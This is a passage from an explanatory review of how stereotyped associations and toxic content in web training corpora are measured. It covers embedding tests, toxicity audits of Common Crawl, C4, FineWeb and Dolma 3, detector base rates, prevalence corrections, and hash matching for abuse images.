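The three shares add up to one, so their average is always a third and the second number is three times the negative share. Take a word that is four times as common near "arab" as near the average group. If half of those sentences are negative, the score is the smaller of 4 and 1.5, which is 1.5. If a tenth are negative, the score is 0.3. A word therefore scores highly only if it is unusually common near the group and the sentences containing both are often negative. With this score, the top negative words for "arab" were "terrorist", "assaults", "wounded" and "bomb", while the positive list included "generosity"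 and "hospitality".

Udagawa and colleagues checked both scores against SeeGULL, a published list of stereotypes about nationalities. The top 500 words by frequency alone contained 25 per cent of the negative stereotypes in SeeGULL, and the top 500 by the joint score contained 47 per cent. Over half were still missing from the joint-score list, either because the method missed them or because they are uncommon in this text, and the comparison can't show which.

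### Negative regard for "white"

More than 20 per cent of the sentences about white people showed negative regard, the highest share in the class for race and ethnicity. Words such as "supremacist", "racists" and "mob" topped the negative list.

The figure shows that when web pages call people white, the context is fairly often unflattering, but not that a fifth of web text about white people is hostile to them. The sample includes only sentences with the keyword, and most sentences about white people don't mention their colour. English-language writers tend to mention it when race is the subject, as in an article about white supremacists, or when they are describing someone's appearance, as in a police report. The neutral list for "white" includes "weighs", "pounds" and "inches", for example. The sample therefore overrepresents these contexts.

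The classifier's instructions also count illegal activity as negative regard, so a factual report that a white man pleaded guilty to assault can be labelled negative regardless of the reporter's attitude toward white men. The labels come from a language model, and Udagawa and colleagues acknowledge that its judgements may be biased. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* found a significant difference in regard between men and women in GAP and attributed it mostly to the measuring tool.

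The embedding tests seem to show the opposite, since White names are closer to pleasant words than Black names are. I see no conflict, because names and labels appear in different sentences.

The name "Brad" appears in wedding announcements and football reports that don't mention race, while "white", as a word for people, appears mostly in text that does. A model learns from both kinds of text, so measuring associations with only names or only group labels doesn't describe how the corpus portrays white people.

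### Weaknesses of the measures

Bias scores from word embeddings partly reflect how common a word is. Valentini and colleagues trained embeddings on English Wikipedia with two standard methods, GloVe and skip-gram, and scored 222,144 words by whether they were closer to female or male words. The most common words scored as male, and with GloVe the rare ones scored as female. The pattern remained when they shuffled all the words in the corpus, which they did five times, even though shuffling kept each word's frequency and removed the context that carries stereotypes. They suspect the cause is the difference in frequency between the gendered words themselves, since "he" occurs 11.8 million times in the corpus and "she" 3.5 million times. Scores based on pointwise mutual information (PMI) showed no clear dependence on frequency, though they leaned slightly male throughout.

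This can't explain the results of the ten association tests, because nine of them also succeed with direct counts. The tests also compare two sets of target words, so an error that affects both sets equally cancels out. The finding about "people" is more likely to be affected, because it comes from comparing one set of mostly common words directly with male and female words, the comparison that went wrong in the shuffled text. The finding may well hold, since Bailey and colleagues used a third method, fastText, and still got their result after removing "he". Running the same test on a shuffled crawl would help to settle the question.

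The choice of embeddings can also change the conclusion. *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings* (Charlesworth, Ghate and colleagues, 2024) sorted 100 character traits by whether they were closer to words for men or women and for White or Black people. With embeddings from Common Crawl, 59 per cent of the traits were associated with White men and 5 per cent with Black women. With GloVe embeddings from another corpus, which included Wikipedia, the figures were 46 and 23 per cent. With one version of the test on BERT, a language model from Google, White women had the largest share, at 61 per cent. More traits were associated with White people than with Black people in all six versions tested, so that result is reasonably robust, but whether men had more traits than women depended on the version.

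Keywords with several senses cause problems for every method. An ordinary embedding has one entry per word, so "white" the colour and "white" the race share one list of numbers. Using baskets of words reduces the problem, and the disambiguation step that Udagawa and colleagues use addresses it directly. Their small model agreed only moderately with the large one, with an average kappa of 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But human annotators did about as well on the few keywords they tried, so some of the disagreement probably comes from ambiguous sentences.

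Co-occurrence also does not show whether a writer endorses an association or only mentions it. Classifying text by regard only partly solves this problem. The negative list for "black" includes "fatally", "cops", "breathe" and "falsely", which looks like coverage of police violence against Black people. If so, either the classifier has labelled sympathetic reports about victims as negative regard, or the words come from a mixture of reports and hostile comments on them. Co-occurrence can still describe what a model is trained on, because pretraining rewards the model for predicting the next word whatever the writer's attitude, but it does not measure prejudice among the people who wrote the text.

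Estimates of stereotyped associations are unstable for groups that are rarely mentioned. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, counted group words in a reconstruction of BERT's training corpus of Wikipedia and books. Words for men made up 1.83 per cent of the corpus, words for women 1.30 per cent, words for Black people 0.062 per cent, words for Muslims 0.028 per cent and words for Jews 0.007 per cent.

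Suppose 200 sentences in the invented corpus mention some small group, and the number expected to contain "nurse" by chance is 0.2. If one sentence does, the PMI is +2.3 bits, a stronger link than between "nurse" and "she". If none does, the PMI is minus infinity. In a corpus a thousand times larger, the expected number is 200 and the estimate is steady. Web corpora are large enough to give steady estimates for most single groups and common words, but this is harder for names and for combinations such as elderly Muslim women. Even with 840 billion tokens, Caliskan and colleagues had to drop some African American names because they were too rare, and then dropped as many European American names at random to keep the sets equal.

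### How common the associations are

There is no good figure for the percentage of web text that contains stereotypes. Measuring it would require a program that recognises stereotyped sentences, and *StereoDetect* (2025) reports that one public classifier labels "Humans eat food" and "Man went to the mosque" as stereotypes. Even a perfect classifier would miss associations that arise from sentences that are harmless individually.

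Researchers usually find the associations they test for, but the ten embedding tests cover associations that psychologists had already found in people or, in two cases, that fit a known pattern of discrimination in hiring. Their success rate therefore doesn't indicate what share of all possible pairs of groups and traits would be skewed. Broader lists give weaker results. *Stereotypical gender actions can be extracted from Web text* (2025) scored about 440 everyday actions by how often men and women appear with them in web text and on Twitter, and these scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.3 for each source.

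A strong association can affect most uses of a word and still appear in very few of a corpus's sentences. In the invented corpus, the ninefold skew for "nurse" comes from 350 sentences, or 0.035 per cent of the total.

These studies provide only indirect evidence about whether associations are diffuse, because they don't report which pages or websites the co-occurrences came from. Nine associations appeared in a tiny sample of C4, so a few hundred unusual pages can't be responsible for them, though a few hundred large websites could be. Counting the same pairs separately for each website would be straightforward, and it would test whether associations are diffuse far better than another score for the whole corpus.

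### Other languages

Most of this evidence is about English, and the methods don't transfer easily to other languages. In Spanish every noun has a grammatical gender, so a list of words like "he" and "she" misses most references to men and women. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias* (Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to identify the nouns and pronouns that refer to people and label their grammatical gender. Masculine references outnumbered feminine ones by 4.0 to 1 and 4.5 to 1 in two samples of 1,000 sentences each from CCAligned, a corpus built from Common Crawl, and the ratio reached 6 to 1 in news text.

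The English versions of the same CCAligned sentences gave a ratio of 1.07 to 1, but this comparison is weak because the English method used a short word list and found only 31 words in the first sample. The true ratio could easily be 2 to 1 in either direction. Spanish also uses the masculine plural for mixed groups, so the method counts "doctores" as male even if half the doctors are women. Derner and colleagues consider that convention itself a form of bias, but the Spanish ratio still combines how often writers mention men with how Spanish grammar works, and it doesn't measure stereotypes about either sex.

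Work on associations in languages other than English has mostly used embeddings. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) measured how strongly historical Japanese text associated occupations with women and compared this with the share of women in each occupation. The correlation was 0.364, far below the 0.90 for American occupations and English web text, but the periods and sources differ too much to attribute the gap to language. For Hindi, *BhashaKritika* (2025) compiled word lists by hand for caste, religion, region and gender, since lists made for American psychology experiments don't cover caste. It ran the tests on text that language models had generated for training, so the results don't describe the Hindi web.

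## How much toxic content web corpora contain

Recent audits mostly find toxic text on 2 to 5 per cent of the pages in English web corpora. *Towards Safer Pretraining*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, gives the most detailed count. It used GPT-4o to label a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. The toxic share was 4.1 per cent in the raw Common Crawl pages, 2.1 per cent in C4 and 3.9 per cent in FineWeb, even though FineWeb had been extensively filtered.

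For each of five kinds of harm, GPT-4o labelled every page as toxic (promoting the harm), topical or safe. Under self-inflicted harm, for example, clinical guidelines on eating disorders are topical and a guide to vomiting quietly is toxic. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of toxic pages, followed by the percentage of topical ones.

| Harm | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
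| Hate and violence | 0.2 / 1.2 | 0.3 / 2.8 | 0.3 / 3.5 |
| Ideological harm | 0.2 / 0.7 | 0.5 / 1.6 | 0.6 / 2.1 |
| Sexual content | 2.2 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.9 / 1.4 |
| Illegal activities | 0.8 / 0.6 | 0.7 / 1.2 | 0.9 / 2.4 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.9 / 0.4 | 0.4 / 0.7 | 1.6 / 1.3 |
| Any harm | 4.1 / 3.4 | 2.1 / 6.8 | 3.9 / 10.6 |

The toxic figures for the five harms add up to slightly more than the totals because some pages promote more than one.

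About half of the toxic pages in Common Crawl are sexual, and most of those are explicit pornography. FineWeb has less than half as much sexual material, so its filters worked on pornography. The other four harms rose from 2.1 per cent of pages in Common Crawl to 3.4 per cent in FineWeb (summing the rows). Filtering raises the share of toxic pages if it removes a larger share of harmless pages than of toxic ones. Common Crawl has more shopping pages, which quality filters tend to drop, while FineWeb has more news and health pages. A filter that dropped 38 per cent of Common Crawl's pages, but none of the pages with these four harms, would turn 2.1 per cent into 3.4. The same effect probably explains why topical content is three times as common in FineWeb as in Common Crawl.

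### The labelling prompt and its test

The prompt gives GPT-4o guidelines for distinguishing discussion of a harm from promotion of it, a few worked examples, and an instruction to reason before answering. A random sample would have contained very few toxic pages, so to build a labelled test set, the researchers first ran a much broader prompt on a million random Common Crawl pages to catch anything remotely related to the five harms. This left about 50,000 pages. They selected pages on every topic from these and added some unrelated ones, for a total of 491. Two specialists labelled the pages independently and then discussed their disagreements. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

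On these pages the prompt had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79 for toxic content overall. (The lower scores given earlier for hate and violence belong to a smaller classifier that the researchers trained on GPT-4o's labels.)

| Harm | Toxic pages in the test set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 43 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Ideological harm | 50 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Sexual content | 41 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
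| Illegal activities | 21 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 12 | 0.59 | 0.83 |

The figures for self-inflicted harm are consistent with a sample of just 17 flagged pages, of which 10 were toxic and seven were false alarms. Self-inflicted harm is the largest toxic category in FineWeb, at 1.6 per cent, so both that estimate and FineWeb's total are less certain than a count of a million pages would suggest.

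These scores don't apply directly to the corpora, because the researchers filled the test set with difficult pages. On a separate set of 1,680 short passages from OpenAI, the same prompt had a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.91. It flagged about a quarter more passages than were toxic in that set, but about a tenth fewer pages than were toxic among the 491.

The choice of model matters even more. With the same prompt and pages, Google's Gemini 2 Flash had a recall of 0.55 and its smaller Gemma 2 only 0.23. The researchers had tuned the wording for GPT-4o, so this is not a fair comparison of the models, but another team that used this prompt with a cheaper model would probably report much less toxic content.

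### Earlier audits

Before language models could do the labelling, researchers relied on word lists and smaller classifiers. *RealToxicityPrompts* applied one such classifier, Perspective API, to GPT-2's training corpus and to OpenWebText, an open imitation of that corpus. Perspective treats a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion. This definition is broader than hate speech but leaves out a politely written guide to fraud. Three of the researchers read 100 OpenWebText documents, and their judgements matched Perspective's in 88 per cent of cases.

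Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, went to Common Crawl itself. They took 1 per cent of the files from the crawl of November and December 2020, which left 5.8 million pages after language filtering, and ran three hate speech detectors on them:

- HateSonar, a simple statistical classifier trained on posts from Twitter and web forums, flagged 4.02 per cent of pages.
- DELIMIT, a neural network trained on social media posts, flagged 5.24 per cent.
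- A list of hateful words and phrases flagged 6.38 per cent, counting only pages with at least three matches.

They used another list, compiled from adult websites, to look for sexual content.

Elazar and colleagues ran the same classifier on ten corpora, including collections of papers, image captions and code. The classifier, trained on 200,000 examples from Wikipedia and Twitter, flagged between 1.1 and 16.5 per cent of documents as toxic, depending on the corpus.

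In 2026, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* scored documents in Dolma 3, a successor to Dolma, for harm on a scale from 0 to 5. It used the *Safety Pretraining* classifier, which was trained on 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4.

| Audit | Corpus | Unit | What counts | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RealToxicityPrompts* | GPT-2's corpus; OpenWebText | Document | Rude or disrespectful text | Perspective, score of 0.5 or more | 4.3%; 2.1% |
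| Luccioni and Viviano | Common Crawl, late 2020 | Page | Hate speech | Two classifiers and a word list | 4.0% to 6.4% |
| Luccioni and Viviano | Common Crawl, late 2020 | Page | Sexual terms | Word list, three or more matches | 1.4% |
| Elazar and colleagues | Ten corpora | Document with any toxic sentence | Toxic language | Classifier | 1.1% to 16.5% |
| Elazar and colleagues | Ten corpora | Document with any match | Offensive words | Word list | 0.01% to 17.0% |
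| *Towards Safer Pretraining* | Common Crawl; C4; FineWeb | Page | Promotion of any of five harms | GPT-4o with a prompt | 4.1%; 2.1%; 3.9% |
| *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* | Dolma 3 | Document | Harm score of 3 or more out of 5 | Small classifier | 4.7% |

### Why the figures differ

Several of these results are close to 4 per cent, largely by coincidence. Luccioni and Viviano's lowest figure for hate speech in Common Crawl is 4.0 per cent. The 4.1 per cent in *Towards Safer Pretraining* is mostly pornography, drugs, hacking and diets, and only 0.2 per cent of pages promote hate or violence. The two audits' figures for hate in the same archive therefore differ by a factor of at least twenty.

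The studies probably sampled different crawls, and GPT-4o missed about two in five of the hateful or violent pages in its test. Neither is nearly enough to explain the gap. A better explanation is that the older detectors couldn't tell hate from discussion of it, since adding the topical pages on hate and violence raises the 0.2 per cent figure to 1.4 per cent. Pornography explains some of the remaining gap. Many of the pages that DELIMIT flagged were adult sites that mention violence against particular ethnic groups, and GPT-4o may have classified such pages as sexual content. The three older detectors also disagreed about which pages to flag. Each found clear hate speech that the others didn't, so their similar totals are weak evidence that any of them is right.

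Estimates differ far less for sexual content, apparently because it is much easier to define and detect than hateful content. GPT-4o flagged 2.2 per cent of Common Crawl pages as sexual, and the word list flagged 1.4 to 2.4 per cent, depending on the number of matches required.

Estimates also depend on whether an audit scores whole documents or individual sentences, and on how it combines the sentence results. *RealToxicityPrompts* gave each document in OpenWebText a single score and found 2.1 per cent of them toxic. Elazar and colleagues counted a document as toxic if their classifier flagged even one sentence, and found 16.5 per cent. The classifiers also differ, so the counting rule may not explain the whole eightfold gap, but it must explain much of it.

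Their ten corpora also show what document length does. The columns for mean length and for offensive words follow from their published counts.

| Corpus | Contents | Mean length (tokens) | Toxic documents, classifier | Toxic documents, word list | Offensive words per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | Pages linked on Reddit | 970 | 16.5% | 13.8% | 477 |
| C4 | Web pages | 421 | 5.8% | 0.01% | 1 |
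| mC4-en | Web pages | 688 | 6.1% | 0.15% | 14 |
| OSCAR | Web pages | 1,103 | 9.6% | 9.0% | 514 |
| The Pile | Mixed | 1,357 | 8.3% | 7.7% | 312 |
| RedPajama | Mixed | 1,100 | 10.3% | 7.9% | 291 |
| S2ORC | Papers | 5,325 | 10.5% | 16.6% | 136 |
| peS2o | Papers | 5,341 | 9.6% | 17.0% | 136 |
| LAION-2B-en | Image captions | 13 | 1.1% | 0.9% | 946 |
| The Stack | Code | 2,801 | 1.2% | 1.9% | 59 |

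Whether peS2o or LAION-2B-en ranks as more toxic depends on whether offensive words are counted per document or per token. The papers in peS2o are 19 times as likely as the image captions in LAION-2B-en to contain a word from the list, but the captions contain seven times as many offensive words per token. Captions average 13 tokens, so few of them have room for an offensive word. Many of the matches in papers are presumably medical terms or quotations.

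Filtering a corpus before the count also changes the results. C4's makers had filtered it with a word list, and Elazar and colleagues found only 47 general offensive words among its 154 billion tokens. They also found 158,000 potentially offensive words for minorities, which the original list had evidently not included. mC4-en has so few matches that its makers probably used a similar list, although Elazar and colleagues name only C4 as filtered with one. The classifier still labels about 6 per cent of the documents in each corpus as toxic.

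Excluding offensive sources doesn't guarantee a less toxic corpus. OpenAI left out links from Reddit communities it considered sexually explicit or offensive when it built GPT-2's corpus, yet Perspective flagged twice as many documents in that corpus as in OpenWebText. At least 40,000 documents in GPT-2's corpus had been shared on r/The_Donald, a pro-Trump community that Reddit later restricted. The cause of the difference is unclear because the two corpora cover different periods and share only about 29 per cent of their documents.

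### Mild and severe toxicity

How much toxic text an audit finds depends heavily on how much evidence it requires. Luccioni and Viviano reported the share of pages that reach one, three and ten matches with their word lists:

| Matches on the page | Hate terms | Sexual terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 17.78% | 2.36% |
| 3 or more | 6.38% | 1.36% |
| 10 or more | 1.16% | 0.73% |

More than one page in six contains a hate term, but only about one in 86 contains ten. A single match is weak evidence that a page is hateful, since the word may have another sense or appear in a news report, which is why Luccioni and Viviano required three matches. Ten matches are better evidence, although a long page can contain ten without being hateful.

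Of the pages with at least one sexual term, 31 per cent have ten or more, compared with 6.5 per cent for hate terms. Pages with ten or more sexual terms (0.73 per cent) are also more common than pages with three to nine (0.63 per cent). Sexual content therefore looks concentrated by page, and hate vocabulary fairly diffuse. This is what one would expect if most sexual vocabulary were on pages devoted to pornography, while hateful vocabulary also appeared occasionally in ordinary writing.

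Sexual terms and hate terms also appear in different kinds of writing. Luccioni and Viviano divided their pages into three equal groups by perplexity, which measures how badly a language model trained on reference text such as Wikipedia predicts a page. The group least like the reference text contained about 90 per cent of the pages with ten or more sexual terms, but only 49 per cent of those with as many hate terms. An even spread would give 33 per cent. Pages with at least one hate term made up 18.95 per cent of the group most like the reference text and 17.19 per cent of the group least like it. A filter that keeps fluent, encyclopedic prose will therefore remove most pornography but leave much of the hate vocabulary.

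Counting words is still a poor measure of severity, because one threat can be worse than a page of swearing. The scores for Dolma 3 are meant to measure severity directly. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, the classifier distributed the documents as follows:

| Score | Label | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe | 77.4% |
| 1 | Minimal | 9.7% |
| 2 | Mild | 8.2% |
| 3 | Moderate | 2.7% |
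| 4 | Significant | 1.0% |
| 5 | Severe | 1.0% |

Nearly 18 per cent of documents are at level 1 or 2, and 2 per cent are at level 4 or 5. The classifier overstates the share at levels 4 and 5. A second annotation by Claude Opus 4.6 confirmed only 2.7 per cent of the severe ratings and lowered 98 per cent of the scores of 4. The classifier rarely made the opposite mistake, since only 3 of 1,000 documents it scored 3 or 4 turned out to be severe. Based on these checks, roughly 0.04 per cent of the corpus, or one document in 2,500, is severe, though this estimate does not properly correct for detector error.

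That estimate could be too low, because nobody rechecked documents with scores below 3. Nobody rechecked the figures for minimal and mild harm either, and a classifier that overrates moderate documents may well overrate mild ones too. However, both figures would have to fall a great deal to be as low as the figure for severe harm. So mildly toxic text is fairly common in web corpora, while severely toxic text is rare as a share of documents, though one in 2,500 is still 400,000 documents in a corpus of a billion.

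Samples of a few million pages are large enough to estimate overall rates. If the pages are a random sample, the sampling error on the 4.1 per cent figure for Common Crawl is only about 0.04 percentage points, far less than the uncertainty from the detector. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025), which describes a search index for FineWeb, correctly argues that such samples can miss rare clusters of toxic text. A sample of a million pages from a crawl of 2.14 billion would include, on average, only half a page from a cluster of 1,000.

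### Languages other than English

Chinese web text seems to be much more polluted than English web text, although the headline figures are easy to misread. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured "pollution", meaning pornography, gambling, online games, video sites and odd fragments of text. The researchers trained a tokenizer on a sample of each corpus. A tokenizer of this kind builds tokens by repeatedly merging characters that often appear next to each other. A language model then sorted the tokens into categories using web search results, and the researchers added up how often each category occurred.

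They applied this to one Chinese snapshot of Common Crawl per year. Adult content made up 24.7 per cent of the count in 2021, 55.9 per cent in 2023, 28.0 per cent in 2024 and 68.7 per cent in 2026. Swings this large within a year or two may come partly from which websites the crawler visited.

Zhang and colleagues go too far in describing the last figure as the share of the 2026 snapshot that is adult content. They counted only tokens of at least three Chinese characters, and most ordinary Chinese words have one or two. Longer tokens form when the same phrase recurs very often, as it does in spam that thousands of pages copy from one template. The method therefore gives extra weight to the kind of text it is meant to measure, and the true share of pornographic pages could be far below two-thirds. It also leaves out hate speech, which usually takes a whole sentence to judge.

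Comparisons between corpora are safer, since the same bias affects all of them. Across 11 Chinese corpora, pollution ranged from 0.5 to 83.4 per cent:

| Corpus (Chinese text) | All pollution | Adult | Gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR | 83.38% | 76.10% | 0.56% |
| mC4 | 25.41% | 0.31% | 23.17% |
| HPLT | 4.95% | 1.95% | 1.61% |
| CulturaX | 3.36% | 0.15% | 2.45% |
| SkyPile | 0.61% | 0.06% | 0.04% |
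| WuDao | 0.50% | 0.10% | 0.01% |

OSCAR and mC4 are broad multilingual collections, while SkyPile and WuDao are Chinese corpora whose makers cleaned them more carefully. mC4 has almost no pornography left but a great deal of gambling content, so its filters evidently caught one kind of spam and missed another. Zhang and colleagues found 106,671 polluted tokens, 96 per cent of which appeared in only one of the 11 corpora, so a word list built from one corpus would miss most of the pollution in another.

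Other European languages have no audits comparable to the English ones. *The German Commons* (2025) describes 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text, in which about 95 per cent of paragraphs had a toxicity score of 0 and none scored above 3 on a scale up to 7. The absence of higher scores in so much text is probably due to the classifier as well as the carefully chosen sources, which should be cleaner than a crawl.

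For *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025), human readers checked samples of text in several languages. In the cleaned text, they found pornography in none of the sampled Arabic or Asturian documents and in 1 per cent of the Bengali ones. They read only 50 documents per language from each group of crawls, too few to rule out a rate of 1 per cent where they found none.

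*Apertus* (2025) describes a multilingual language model whose developers trained toxicity classifiers for nine languages and removed the 5 per cent of documents with the highest scores in each. This 5 per cent is a quota that would be the same however much toxic content the corpus contained, so it does not measure prevalence.

Better comparisons between languages should soon be possible, because Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) released labels in *propella-1* for more than three billion documents in English and 14 other European languages. The labels include a five-level content safety rating. They cover German, Spanish, French, Italian, Swedish and Finnish pages that all went through the same pipeline, so anyone can count how often each rating occurs in each language. However, Idahl and colleagues tested their labelling model against Gemini 3 Pro instead of human readers, so a difference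 between Finnish and Spanish could come from the model rather than the pages.

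## Finding and estimating rare extreme content

Even a few pages of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in a corpus matter, because possessing it is a crime and every copy harms the child shown. A detector that estimates the amount of pornography reasonably well can be nearly useless for content this rare, because its false positives far outnumber the pages it should find.

### Base rates

Take a detector with a recall of 80 per cent and a false positive rate of 2 per cent, which would be respectable for hate speech. On a million pages, it would produce these results:

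| Prevalence | Toxic pages | Toxic pages flagged | Harmless pages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 8,000 | 19,800 | 29% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 19,980 | 3.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 80 | 19,998 | 0.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 8 | 20,000 | 0.04% |

At 1 per cent prevalence, the detector flags 27,800 pages, of which 29 per cent are toxic. At a prevalence of one in 100,000, it flags about 20,000 pages, of which 8 are toxic. Checking those 20,000 at one page a minute would take one person about eight weeks of full-time work.

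The detector has the same recall (80 per cent) and false positive rate (2 per cent) in every row. A flag multiplies the odds that a page is toxic by the ratio of the two, which is 40. That is useful when one page in a hundred is toxic, but when one in 100,000 is, only about one flagged page in 2,500 is toxic. For half the flagged pages to be toxic at that prevalence, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.0008 per cent.

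This is probably why so few of the "severe" ratings for Dolma 3 held up on a second check. If one document in 2,500 really is severe, a false positive rate of just under 1 per cent would make nearly all of those ratings wrong.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If a detector's error rates are known, one can work backwards from the share of pages it flags to the true prevalence. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening tests. Write *p* for the true prevalence, *r* for recall, *f* for the false positive rate and *q* for the share of pages flagged. The flagged pages are the toxic ones that the detector catches plus the harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

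*q* = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

In the first row of the table, *q* is 2.78 per cent, so the estimate is (0.0278 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 0.01. The correction recovers the true 1 per cent from a count nearly three times too high, but it can't identify which flagged pages are toxic.

The formula fails if recall equals the false positive rate, because the detector is then no better than chance and the denominator is zero. A more common problem is a small error in *f*. Suppose the false positive rate is 2 per cent but a test measured it as 1.9 per cent. At 1 per cent prevalence the estimate becomes 1.13 per cent, an error most people would accept. At a prevalence of one in 100,000 the estimate becomes 0.13 per cent, about 130 times too high. If the test had measured the rate as 2.1 per cent, the estimate at that prevalence would be negative.

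A larger test set reduces this error very slowly. Measuring a 2 per cent false positive rate to within a tenth of a percentage point takes nearly 80,000 labelled harmless pages. Distinguishing a prevalence of one in 100,000 from zero with this detector would take more than a billion, and labelling that many pages would make the correction unnecessary. The test pages must also resemble those in the corpus, because a false positive rate measured on Twitter posts may be quite wrong for medical websites.

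### Enriched test sets

Researchers usually test detectors on sets to which they have added toxic pages, which makes precision much higher than it would be on a corpus. If half of 1,000 test pages are toxic, the detector above flags 400 of the 500 toxic pages and 10 of the 500 harmless ones, for a precision of 98 per cent. On a corpus where one page in a hundred is toxic, its precision is 29 per cent.

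Recall and the false positive rate carry over better from an enriched test set to the corpus, because recall depends only on the toxic pages and the false positive rate only on the harmless ones. One can measure both on the enriched set and use them to calculate precision at any prevalence. But the harmless pages in a test set are often chosen to be hard to classify, as they were among the 491 pages used for *Towards Safer Pretraining*. A detector makes more mistakes on news reports about massacres than on recipes, so its false positive rate is probably lower on the corpus than on the test set, which would make the calculated precision too low.

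A perfect score on a small test set is also weak evidence. By the rule explained next, a detector that flags none of 500 harmless pages could still have a false positive rate of 0.6 per cent, or 6,000 false alarms per million harmless pages.

### What a clean sample rules out

Reading a random sample avoids the detector's errors, but the sample has to be very large. If a share *p* of pages contains some kind of content, the chance that *n* random pages contain none of it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if none of the *n* pages contains the content, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its prevalence is about 3/*n*.

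If a sample of three million pages contains no extreme content, the prevalence could still be one in a million. At that rate, Common Crawl's August 2026 archive would contain 2,140 such pages.

The rule assumes that the checker misses nothing. If the checker's recall is 80 per cent, the limit rises to 3.75/*n*. The rule also assumes that pages were sampled individually. Sampling whole websites requires many more pages, because a thousand clean pages from one cookery site are hardly more informative than ten.

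Estimating the prevalence of rare content requires checking far more pages than showing that its prevalence is low. The error of an estimate depends mainly on the number of cases found, and it takes about 100 cases to be reasonably sure that the estimate is within 20 per cent of the true value. If the content appears on one page in a million, finding 100 cases means checking about 100 million pages.

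### Better search designs

Suppose a corpus of 100 million pages has 1,000 extreme ones, and a team can read about 20,000 pages. A random sample of that size would probably contain no extreme pages. In better designs, the team mostly reads pages that are likely to be extreme.

In stratified sampling, the team divides the corpus into groups and samples each at its own rate. The detector from the table would flag about two million pages, including 800 of the extreme ones, and leave the other 200 among the remaining 98 million. If the team reads 10,000 pages from each group, it should find about four extreme pages in the flagged group, which scales up to 800, and probably none in the rest. But finding none in 10,000 pages would still be consistent with more than 29,000 extreme pages among the 98 million. Stratified sampling can therefore establish a fairly good minimum for rare content, but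 the maximum remains very uncertain.

The team can find cases better by running a second, more expensive detector on the two million flagged pages. If it has a recall of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent, it keeps 720 extreme pages and about 20,000 harmless ones, and the team can read them all. But the second detector also misses some extreme pages, so overall recall drops to 72 per cent. More harmless pages would probably get through in practice, because a medical page that fools the first detector is likely to fool the second as well. *Towards Safer Pretraining* built its test set in a similar way.

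In active learning, people label a few pages, train a classifier on them, and use its scores to select the next pages to label, usually those with the most uncertain classification or the highest probability of being toxic. After several rounds, the classifier can detect kinds of content that the first version missed. The labelled pages can't serve as a sample for estimating prevalence, because they were selected using the classifier's scores. Estimating prevalence requires stopping training and drawing new random pages from each range of scores. Active learning can also keep missing a kind of toxic content if nothing in the first batch resembles it.

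Checking URLs against a list of known websites takes little compute and needs no classifier, but offenders move to new sites, and much illegal material is on sites that nobody could sensibly block.

### Hash matching

Hash matching finds abuse images that investigators have already identified, with almost no false alarms. A hash is a short string of characters that software computes from a file. A child-protection body computes hashes of confirmed abuse images and shares the list, and a developer compares it with the hashes of its own files. The developer never has to see the images, and nobody can turn a hash back into a picture.

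Cryptographic hashes such as MD5 match only identical files. MD5 has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so comparing six billion images with a list of sixteen million will practically never produce a match by accident. The false positive rate is therefore close to zero, apart from mistakes in the list itself, which avoids the base-rate problem. According to the *2025 CyberTipline Report*, analysts at the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) review an image or video at least three times before adding it to the center's list. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies.

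Changing a single pixel of an image completely changes its cryptographic hash, so these hashes miss altered copies. Perceptual hashes, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, record the broad visual pattern of an image, so a resized or recompressed copy still has a similar hash. The user sets how similar two hashes must be to count as a match. A looser setting catches more altered copies but also produces more false matches.

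Neither kind can find an image that isn't on the list. UK border officers use a similar tool to scan phones for images in a police database. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) acknowledges that this tool will not detect newly made material that hasn't yet been added to the database.

These lists cover images and videos, which limits their use for text corpora. Text can also be illegal. The factsheet describes a UK offence of possessing any item that contains advice on sexually abusing children, and such advice could end up in a web corpus. Hashes of known pages would catch exact copies but miss lightly rewritten ones, so developers would still need classifiers.

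### The LAION-5B investigation

The best-documented search for illegal material in a training dataset is reported in Thiel (2023), *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, which investigated LAION-5B, a dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. The German nonprofit LAION built the dataset by taking more than 5.85 billion entries from Common Crawl. Each entry has a link to an image, a caption and a few automatic scores, including one for how likely the image is to be "unsafe", which mostly means sexual. The images remain on the web, so anyone who wants to train a model on them has to download them. The image captions in the earlier comparison of ten corpora are the English part of this dataset.

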